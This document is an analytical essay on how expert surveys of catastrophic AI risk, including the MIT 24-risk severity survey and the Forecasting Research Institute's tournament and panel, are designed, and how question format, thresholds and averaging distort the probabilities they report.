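The 100-point total makes sense only if each point goes to the worst level that harm reaches. A respondent who is sure that minor harm will happen, but sees a 30% chance that things get no worse, should therefore give minor harm 30 points. If she instead thought the only possible outcomes were minor harm and a catastrophe, and gave the catastrophe a 20% chance, she should enter 80 points for minor harm and 20 for catastrophe.

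A respondent who answered literally and then scaled her answers down to total 100 points would give catastrophe 6 points instead of the 20 she means. Her mean severity score would drop from 3.3 to about 2.3, a bigger change than any of the survey's mitigations produced.

MIT FutureTech clearly intended the points to describe the worst level of harm reached. Its worked example adds the shares for substantial, severe and catastrophic harm to get the chance of "substantial or worse", which is valid only if no possible future is counted at more than one level. The instruction about several kinds of harm also fits this reading, although its wording could have confused people. MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level if multiple types of harm were "possible". Catastrophe is nearly always possible, so an expert who took that literally would put all 100 points on it. The team presumably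 wanted experts to imagine each way the five years might go, grade it by its worst harm, and divide the points according to how likely each grade was.

Some experts' comments show that they gave few or no points to the lower levels because they believed worse harm had already occurred. One gave no points to minor harm from competitive dynamics because families had already linked chatbots to suicides, and a death counts as substantial harm. Another left 0.1% on each of the bottom two levels for disinformation, arguing that AI-assisted operations in the war in Ukraine had already led to deaths.

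Other comments read more like forecasts of how often each kind of incident will happen. An expert on privacy expected "frequent substantial incidents" and some severe ones, and thought substantial ones would stay common with mitigations. An expert on human agency predicted frequent minor harms and occasional substantial or severe ones. If experts distribute points by frequency, they give catastrophe far too few. For example, an expert who expects 1,000 incidents and is certain that one will be catastrophic should give catastrophe all 100 points, but would give it only a tenth of a point by frequency.

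These comments don't show how common each reading was, because the team chose three to five per risk for variety and clarity. The reported pilot findings don't show this either. Six experts talked through their reasoning as they filled in a draft. Saeri and colleagues report what they learned from this about the thresholds, the scenarios and the horizon, but nothing about the phrase "to occur".

### The missing range between $10 billion and $100 billion

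The team raised the floor for catastrophic financial loss after the pilot, because testers thought $10 billion was too low compared with the other levels, and this created the gap. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate of damage already above that floor, which is for the yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide.

The survey's five-year period makes the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion more important, because the estimate was for one year. A risk that costs a little over $10 billion a year costs a little over $50 billion in five years, which is in the middle of the gap. Any steady loss between $2 billion and $20 billion a year falls in the gap. One respondent, writing about unemployment, asked which category to choose for a loss in this range, and the rubric doesn't specify one.

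Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that losses will fall in the gap and a 10% chance that they will be higher still. She gives catastrophe 40 points if she rounds losses in the gap up, and 10 if she rounds them down. Under the original floor of $10 billion, she would have given catastrophe 40 points without rounding.

It's also unclear whether experts were meant to add up losses across events. Comments on fraud, cyberattacks and false information put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, which isn't in the rubric and is presumably $100 billion divided by five years. On that reading, these risks are already catastrophic, as the comments on fraud and cyberattacks argue, and the five-year probability should be close to 100%. An expert on power centralisation seems to have considered individual events instead, such as a big company forcing a rival start-up into a distressed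 sale, and those losses came out as severe.

One expert on unequal performance asked whether the survey meant all the harm that AI systems cause, or only the harm beyond what would have happened without them. A biased formula for kidney function may keep some patients off the transplant list, but the alternative might be an expensive test that their insurance doesn't cover. The expert on unemployment made a similar point. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

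When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on a web forum, a reader named Vasco Grilo raised the same issue, asking how much the probabilities would change if the question covered every source of risk and not just AI. If the answer was "not much", he suggested, AI might simply have become associated with risks that existed anyway. The survey can't rule this out, because it had no question about harm from all causes. The objection is serious for fraud or environmental damage, where large losses predate AI, but weaker for AI that pursues its own goals.

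### Are the rows equally bad?

The authors suspect that authoritarian lock-in is worse than the million deaths at the same level of the rubric, and the columns for physical harm and financial loss are mismatched too. Substantial harm starts at one death or $1 million, and severe harm at 100 deaths or $100 million (taking "casualties" to mean deaths), so both levels equate one death with $1 million. Catastrophe starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. To keep the same rate, the floor would have to be $1 trillion. The pilot testers were right that $10 billion was too low, since that would have equated a death with $10,000.

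So a risk that mainly costs money can reach the top level more easily than one that mainly kills people. This could partly explain why inequality and environmental harm rank with weapons among the risks with the highest chance of catastrophe under mitigations, although the survey didn't record which column each expert had in mind.

Saeri and colleagues suspect that some experts concentrated on whichever column of the rubric was easiest to quantify. At least one expert, rating disinformation, used only the column for democratic norms because it seemed the most relevant, and so may have missed worse harm in other columns. The researchers say that making the levels equivalent across kinds of harm would be hard without a separate Delphi study to agree on a severity scale, so they adjusted the thresholds after the pilot instead. They argue that they needed some rubric to compare risks as different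 as toxic content and bioweapons, and that they used the best they could find.

The rubric has no column for AI welfare, one of the 24 risks. It covers harm to people, property, institutions and the environment, so the authors told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Many struggled to do this. One put the chance that the risk amounted to nothing above 99.999%, but thought that otherwise the suffering could be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. The authors left AI welfare out of their main figures and warn readers not to take its low ratings to mean that it's unimportant.

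### The results

Experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. These include the five risks with the highest mean severity, which the table shows along with the number of experts who claimed expertise in each.

| Risk | Experts | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
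| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Three are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Every risk stayed above 5%, including AI welfare, though the authors say they don't trust its ratings. Mean severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, and the drop was statistically significant for each of the 24 risks.

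The biggest drops in percentage points came where the chance of catastrophe had been high to begin with. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that a high number may have more room to fall. They say their design can't distinguish between these explanations. Proportional drops are a bit more informative. Competitive dynamics fell by more than half, dangerous capabilities by a little under half, and power centralisation by about 40%. Environmental harm fell by only about 30%, if PPC Land, a trade news site, is right that it started at 17% (the site misreports some of the survey's other results). Room to fall can't explain why competitive dynamics had a so much larger proportional drop than power centralisation, which started higher.

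One expert's comment suggests some caution about all of these drops. This respondent, who had moved about five percentage points between scenarios, wondered how much bias there was in "a shift of a round number like 5-10%". Experts answered for both scenarios, and one had "mitigations" in its name, so most people would feel they ought to lower their numbers at least a little for that one.

### How much weight the 10% line can bear

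The authors describe 10% as a reference level for comparing 24 distributions, not as an objective threshold. They warn that small changes to the rubric, such as a different floor for financial loss, could move individual risks across it. A different choice of experts could also do this. The interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes 10%.

The list of five risks that stay above 10% under mitigations is even more fragile. All five are at 11 or 12%, and AI that pursues its own goals is just below the cutoff at 9%. Intervals under business as usual extend at least four points on each side of the mean. If the intervals under mitigations are similarly wide, a different panel could easily have produced a different list.

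The team calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new panels at random from the experts who answered and measuring how much the mean varies. The intervals reflect how much the result depends on which experts took part, but not whether those experts are right or whether they all read the question the same way.

The paper calls 10% a reference level, then says many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", citing US guidelines for dams. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public web page, repeats this without the footnote about the reference level. The comparison is loose because guidelines for dams concern the failure of a particular structure, for which engineers can estimate the strength of the concrete and the frequency of floods, while the survey's 10%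 is an average of opinions about whether any of ten very different things will happen. The number still matters, and a true 10% chance of a million deaths would be intolerable by any standard, but the survey didn't measure the true chance.

### What the means hide

The paper gives means for the chance of catastrophe, but not medians or the number of experts who gave it no points, so readers can't tell whether 21.5% was a typical answer or an average of very different ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's interactive chart, *Severity Rankings*, describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", and its *Delphi findings* page describes the figures for each level as percentages of expert responses. But experts spread points across the levels instead of choosing one, and the figure is the average number of points they gave to catastrophe. It would be 21.5% if every expert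 had given catastrophe 21.5 points.

The experts' answers almost certainly varied widely. A 95% interval for a mean is about 3.9 standard deviations wide, divided by the square root of the number of people, so an interval 9.5 points wide from 120 experts implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. The same calculation gives between 20 and 29 points for the other four risks in the table, and in every case the standard deviation is larger than the mean. This assumes that everyone who claimed expertise answered the severity question, but the conclusion would hold even if a fair number didn't.

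Answers can't go below zero, so when the spread is larger than the mean, usually most people gave low numbers and a few gave very high ones. The median expert therefore probably gave dangerous capabilities well under 21.5%. For weapons and cyberattacks, the mean would be the published 21.0% if ten experts answered 90% and another 74 averaged just under 12%. A handful of experts who believed that cybercrime already passes the threshold could have raised the mean that much. Fewer than 18 risks would very likely reach 10% if medians were used instead of means.

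The comments fit this picture. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe. Another, rating discrimination under business as usual, gave 70 points to substantial harm and 30 to severe, leaving none for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues say that experts disagreed most in the tails and diverged sharply over how much probability to put on the worst outcomes.

The mean is still the probability to act on if each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, and ignoring a worried minority would then be a mistake. But an official can't tell from a mean of around 20% whether the field is moderately worried or a few people in it are very worried, and she might want to respond differently in each case.

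### Why the risks can't be added up

Adding up the chances of catastrophe for the five risks in the table gives a meaningless total (89.9%), as the authors' warning about correlated catastrophes implies. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on how the risks are related. For eighteen risks at 10% each, it would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if the same event lay behind all eighteen.

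Some of the overlap comes from the definitions. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from the capabilities themselves, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. The authors accept that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. An expert who rated both risks should have counted that scenario under both.

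Some risks on the list cause others. The expert who gave governance failure 40% reasoned that it leads directly to racing between developers and unsafe deployment, which then lead to dangerous systems. An expert on transparency did the opposite, giving that risk a low chance of harm because any damage would show up under other headings. Both approaches are reasonable, but if one panel counts the damage that follows from its risk and another leaves it out, the ranking partly reflects that difference in counting. For example, if a rushed and poorly regulated AI model helped terrorists build a weapon, the disaster could be counted under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons, or only under weapons.

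## AI surveys that ask about one threshold at a time

When a survey asks a separate yes-or-no question about each threshold of harm, a forecaster can give a worse outcome a higher probability, such as 2% for a catastrophe and 3% for human extinction. Dividing 100 points among levels of harm prevents this error. But each separate question concerns one defined event that will either happen or not, so researchers can eventually score the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two large projects that ask separate questions and cover AI, a tournament in 2022 and a panel that began in 2025.

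### Two thresholds in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried, mostly without success, to change each other's minds.

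The institute asked about two thresholds for AI, as it did for several other dangers. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the world's people died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The medians below come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. Each ratio is one median divided by the other.

| Harm caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
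|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Ratio | 6% | 22% | 25% |

No one can coherently make extinction by 2100 more likely than catastrophe by 2100, and the medians follow this rule at every date. Extinction is defined by the number of survivors and catastrophe by deaths in a short period, so humanity might go extinct without a catastrophe if it dwindled slowly, for instance because people stopped having children. But 2100 is too soon for that. If no more than 10% of the people alive at the start of any five-year period died during it, at least 90% of the population would remain each time. After 16 such periods, or 80 years, at least 18% would remain, which is well over a billion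 people.

Each ratio is roughly the probability that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. It is approximate because the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of individual forecasters' ratios. The superforecasters' 18% for AI is about ten times their ratio for nuclear war, which they gave a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction by 2100. They thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe but less likely to cause extinction, and a survey that asked about only one threshold would not have shown this.

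The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* doesn't mention a rule for handling forecasters who gave extinction a higher probability than catastrophe. The superforecaster medians for the two AI questions each come from 88 people, and the expert medians come from 30 people for catastrophe and 29 for extinction. The organisers therefore can't have dropped many extinction answers while keeping the same people's catastrophe answers. They may have removed some people from both questions, or asked them to revise, and the counts wouldn't show it.

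Medians can also hide incoherent answers, where an expert gives extinction a higher probability than catastrophe even though catastrophe includes extinction. Suppose five experts give catastrophe 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%, and in the same order give extinction 1.5, 2.5, 0, 4.5 and 5.5%. Four of the five are incoherent, yet the medians are 3% and 2.5%, which look coherent. In the tournament, the medians for catastrophe were at least four times those for extinction, so reversed answers on that scale are improbable, but a minority of experts could easily have given them.

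The institute also asked a separate question about all causes together. The median superforecaster gave 9% to a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 1% to extinction, and the median expert gave 20% and 6%. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% for extinction from any cause. Some of the difference may come from dangers missing from the list, but medians needn't add up even when every forecaster's answers do. If one forecaster gives AI 10% and nuclear war 0%, a second gives the reverse, and a third gives 0% to both, the medians are 0% for AI, 0% for nuclear war and 10% for the two together.

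All of this depends on people being able to tell one in a million from one in ten thousand. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, told Luisa Rodriguez that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thought the figures might be too high or too low but were still worth recording so that people could compare them.

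### When the event changes between questions

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered had given a median probability of 0.225% to human extinction from AI by 2100. Under the AGI assumption, their median was 1%. Hadshar concludes that the assumption more than quadrupled their estimate. If so, the two estimates are consistent only when the probability of AGI by 2070 is at most 22.5%, because a higher probability multiplied by 1% would exceed 0.225%.

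But the follow-up question was about "human extinction", without the words "caused by AI". Someone who took it literally would have included nuclear war and every other cause. On that reading, the superforecasters' 1% under the AGI assumption was no higher than their 1% for extinction from any cause. The AI experts' median under the assumption was 6%, the same as the figure that experts across the whole tournament gave for extinction from any cause. That match may be a coincidence, and participants probably guessed that the question was about AI, but the missing words make it unclear whether the assumption changed anyone's estimate.

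Karger describes a later project with 22 people that has a similar problem. The "concerned" group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The institute then asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, adding cases where AI halves the population and leaves people much worse off. The concerned group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Karger takes this to mean that the two sides mainly disagree about timing. That's plausible, but the new question had both a longer horizon and a lower threshold, and neither change can lower a coherent forecaster's probability. Without a question that changed only one of them, we can't tell how much of the sceptics' jump came from each.

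### How the short-run forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but the tournament also had questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of 172 questions, all with answers known by mid-2025. The AI questions among them were about benchmarks and other signs of progress, not harm.

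Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across that result and three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

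Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple forecast that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the whole group's forecasts was better than a typical member's by about one standard deviation.

The superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts in this check, and participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. This weakens the common argument for preferring the superforecasters' low risk estimates because of their track record, but it doesn't support the experts' higher estimates.

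Another argument for the low numbers, reported by Hadshar, is that the participants who were best at predicting each other's answers gave lower risks. The institute rewarded these predictions, a method called reciprocal scoring, for forecasts beyond 2030 because nobody would know the outcomes for decades. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts, but the top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time talking to each other.

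### The 2026 panel's mild and extreme thresholds

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. The ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a fairly mild threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a probability of 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. In the tournament, the superforecasters had been far less worried than the experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity,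 but here they thought harm slightly more likely than the experts did. The tournament had a different panel, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the two groups may disagree much more about extreme harms than about whether AI will cause a serious accident.

The extreme threshold was the same as the tournament's. The panel's experts answered once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress:

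| Median expert, AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament's AI experts, no assumption | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The published medians are coherent as far as can be checked, since the extreme event is far less likely than the mild one and the probabilities in each row rise with time. But the two thresholds are far apart. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, 16 million times the 50 deaths that count as the mild event, and the panel answered no questions about levels in between. An official who wants the chance of 10,000 deaths, or of a million, would have to estimate it by drawing a curve through two points.

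The experts gave more detail about when the mild event might happen. If it happens by 2050, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying these by the 62% chance that it happens by 2050 gives about 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. If "by" means by the end of the year, the chance that the event happens in a given year, if it hasn't already, is about 3% until 2031, 5% from 2032 to 2035 and 4% after that. So the experts may expect the risk to be highest in the early 2030s, although rounding in their answers could produce a difference that small.

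The institute also calculated how much of each respondent's total risk of catastrophe by 2100 came from AI. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. If the 2% risk from AI under slow progress is about 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which leaves about 5% for catastrophes that AI doesn't cause. Under rapid progress, the risk is 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, which also leaves 5%. This is consistent with experts thinking that rapid AI progress adds new dangers without much effect on the old ones. Other answers would also be coherent, since AI might help to prevent pandemics or wars.

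If progress is rapid, the experts' estimate is five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. The institute put the fivefold figure in its headline.

The answer to a yes-or-no question also depends on its exact wording. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the round closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

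### A share of votes is not a probability

Combining the slow and rapid figures into one overall risk requires knowing how likely each kind of progress is. The institute seemed to have published those probabilities in 2025. In its first report on the panel, the average expert put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 23% and of slow progress at 28%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the panel hadn't answered that question. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The answers aren't probabilities of the scenarios, partly because even the closest match may be a poor one. The more serious problem is that they forecast a share of panellists, and predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving her a 55% chance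 of winning.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 70% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her predicted share for "rapid" is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 20 = 25%, two and a half times her probability. The two numbers are guaranteed to agree only if she expects the panel to be unanimous. A coherence check would not have caught the mistake, because vote shares add up to 100% just as category probabilities do. The institute's corrected report describes the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

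*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This appears to be the survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes in Romanian. The reported results are percentages of respondents who chose a verbal answer, not probabilities over ordered outcomes. For example, 30.4% found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years.

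One question did have ordered outcomes. It asked about AI's long-term effect on humanity, and 48.5% of the researchers expected it to be very or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. The last figure is the share of researchers who chose that answer, not the probability of an extremely bad outcome. If all 103 researchers had thought that an extremely bad outcome had a 20% chance and a good one 80%, every one of them might have picked "good", and the survey would have recorded no concern.

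### Bands instead of exact numbers

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and spacecraft use probabilistic risk assessment, which traces how a failure could unfold and estimates how likely and how harmful each path is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI systems. Assessors work out how each of a system's capabilities, its knowledge and its access to the world could lead to harm in society, and record their evidence and assumptions. They choose a severity band and a likelihood band for each risk, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. The bands are on the scale of orders of magnitude because there are no records from which to calculate a precise rate.

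Probability bands suit experts who doubt they can give a precise figure. An expert unsure whether the chance is 2% or 8% can choose a band from 1 to 10%. Bands also hide some inconsistencies. Catastrophe can't be more likely than severe harm or worse, which includes it, but an expert who would give 5% for catastrophe and 3% for severe harm or worse would choose the same band for both. Larger reversals, which matter most, are more likely to show up because they are more likely to put catastrophe in a higher band.

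The bands make comparisons between risks less precise, since a risk at 1.5% and one at 9% would look the same. One severity band paired with one likelihood band also gives only a single point, so an assessor who wants a risk curve has to rate several levels of harm for the same risk. The framework has a narrower purpose than the panels, because assessors use it to inform decisions about particular AI systems, not to forecast the effects of AI as a whole.

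### Why 15% and 21.5% don't fit together

The panel's figures imply about a 15% chance that an AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2031. This is a rough calculation, not a published estimate, and multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of their product. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities alone would cause a catastrophe by September 2030. That survey defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. Any single event that bad would also meet the panel's threshold, and the panel allowed an extra year, so on deaths and money its probability should be the higher of the two.

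The mismatch is larger than six points, because 21.5% is only the minimum chance that at least one of the 24 risks becomes catastrophic, and much of the panel's 15% must be for accidents that kill dozens or hundreds of people, far fewer than a million.

The two figures probably differ partly because the panel published medians, while the 272-expert survey published means, and its mean for dangerous capabilities was probably well above the median. If the ratio were the same as in the 2023 survey of AI conference authors, where the mean was 16.2% and the median 5%, the median expert would have said about 7%, and the two figures would no longer conflict. Means aren't always higher than medians, though, because they are pulled up when most answers are low and down when most are high. When 135 people had answered *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* on the forecasting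 website Metaculus, the median was 75% and the mean 64.1%.

That Metaculus question also shows how much an estimate depends on the threshold. It covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage by the same date as the panel's 15% estimate. Its death threshold is higher than the panel's and it excludes deliberate misuse, but its financial threshold is a hundred times lower, and the forecasters' probability was five times as high.

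The 272 experts could also count intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy. This matters more for power centralisation than for dangerous capabilities, where the obvious fears are weapons and cyberattacks. On a separate question about democracy, the panel's median expert gave about a 25% chance that, under rapid progress, two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. That outcome is milder than the worldwide collapse in the survey's top row, and its deadline is ten years later.

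The panel also asked about a single event, while some of the 272 experts added up losses over the five years. Reports of the survey don't make this distinction clear. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) defined a catastrophic outcome as "an event", while MIT Sloan more loosely described harms that include "the potential for" more than a million deaths. Adding up losses makes a big difference for cybercrime, where even the panel's slow-progress forecasts total more than $100 billion. Under rapid progress, its median expert expects reported losses of $31 billion in 2026, $50 billion in 2028 and $70 billion in 2031, with a one-in-four chance that the 2031 figure is $93 billion or more. AI won't cause all of these losses.

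Estimates also depend on which experts answer. The tournament's AI experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 12% chance with no assumption about progress, more than the newer panel's experts gave even under rapid progress. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The 272 experts were partly self-selected, and they then chose which risks to rate. If the choice of experts can move an estimate this much, it could by itself explain the difference between 15% and 21.5%.

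The format may also have contributed, since dividing points among five levels encourages people to put some on each, and a yes-or-no question doesn't. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much each of these differences matters. Asking one panel both sets of questions would remove the effect of who was asked, and medians from the 272-expert survey would show the effect of averaging without a new survey.

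## Experiments on how the form of the question changes the answer

Experts can give coherent answers to two versions of the same question and still give different probabilities, because people base part of their answer on the question itself. Most experiments on this used students or members of the public. The largest survey of AI researchers covered here also varied its questions at random, so it provides some direct evidence about people who know the subject.

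### The pull towards equal shares

Partition dependence means that people's probabilities depend on how a question divides up the outcomes. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed this in five studies. They think a typical person starts by giving every category the same probability, then moves each figure towards what she believes, but not far enough. With five levels of harm she starts from 20% for each, and with two she starts from 50% for each.

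Fox and Clemen found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split across whatever categories the question lists. The bias appeared both for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis, who help others to state probabilities, showed it too. Earlier researchers had seen something similar with fault trees, which are diagrams that list the ways a system can fail. They had suggested that people might forget causes that aren't on the list, read the categories differently, or assume that the researcher chose them for a reason. Fox and Clemen found that these explanations couldn't fully account for their results.

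Even the grammar of a question can suggest the categories. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than any other day of the next week, and others how likely the hottest day of the week was to be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't) and the second suggests seven. Answers leaned towards 1/2 with the first wording and 1/7 with the second. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication that fixed its methods in advance, found support for the effect but described it as more dependent on context than expected. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people's lower and upper probabilities also shifted with the categories, so letting people give a range doesn't solve the problem.

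The simplest model of the pull is a weighted average. If w is the weight on equal shares and n is the number of categories, then

stated probability = (1 − w) × real belief + w ÷ n

The true weight for AI experts is unknown. With a weight of 25%, chosen only for illustration, an expert's beliefs about catastrophe would come out like this:

| What she believes | Her points for catastrophe, out of 100 over five levels | Her answer to a yes-or-no question |
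|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 8.75 | 16.25% |
| 20% | 20 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 35 | 42.5% |

Yes-or-no questions also pull answers toward equal probabilities. Because they have only two categories, they should inflate the answer for an unlikely event more than a five-way division does.

### What the pull could explain in the 100-point survey

In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24 risks, even with mitigations. If experts' answers gave 25% weight to an equal split across the levels of harm, the estimate would be 5% even if nobody believed a catastrophe was possible, so this bias could explain much of why no estimate fell lower. It could also have raised some middling risks above the 10% threshold, since a published 10% would then reflect a belief of about 6.7%.

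A pull towards 20% can't explain the figures at the top of the list. Experts gave dangerous capabilities 21.5% and weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%, so the pull would have lowered both slightly. It would also have moved mean severity scores towards 3, the middle of the scale. If the pull had a 25% weight, the published top score of 3.49 would have been about 3.65 without it, and the real effect of mitigations would be a third larger than published. The pull therefore makes mild risks look too dangerous and the worst risks a little too mild. It wouldn't change the order of the risks if it affected every group of raters equally, but it would probably be stronger for people who knew less about their risk.

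No published AI survey seems to have tested whether redrawing the levels changes experts' answers. A simple test would give half the experts the usual five levels and the other half six, with catastrophe divided into "1 million to 100 million deaths" and "more than 100 million deaths", and equivalent divisions in the other columns. The two top levels together cover the same outcomes as the old one, so their total probability shouldn't change. But if experts' answers give 25% weight to equal probabilities for every level, that part of their answers would contribute 8.3 percentage points to the two top levels combined, instead of 5 to the old one.

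A rise of 3.3 points would be hard to detect for a single risk. If experts vary as much as the published intervals imply, with a standard deviation of about 27 points, a researcher would need roughly 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Pooling the results for all 24 risks would help, as would changing the harm levels more, for example by using three catastrophic levels and only one below severe.

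### Naming the parts of a risk

A longer description of an event can also make it seem more likely. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions, not to events themselves. In their best-known example, one group of students gave a probability of 58% that a person's death was from natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their probabilities added up to 73%. Psychologists call this subadditivity, because the probability given to the whole is less than the sum of those given to its parts. Spelling out the parts is called unpacking.

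Unpacking differs from the pull towards equal shares, though both can affect the same answer. Unpacking reminds people of possibilities or makes them seem more important, so it can raise the probability people give an event even when the number of categories stays the same.

The survey of 272 experts defined catastrophe in ten columns, including a breakdown of society and a total surveillance state. Adding a column ought to raise the probability experts give, because more futures then count as catastrophic. But each column also prompts experts to imagine another way things could go wrong, which might raise their answers by more than the probability of those extra futures. Asking half the experts about deaths alone wouldn't separate the two effects. A better experiment would keep the definition constant and vary only whether the question lists examples of it.

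Unpacking doesn't always have this effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median chances of extinction from four separate causes added up to less than half their median for extinction from any cause, which doesn't suggest strong subadditivity.

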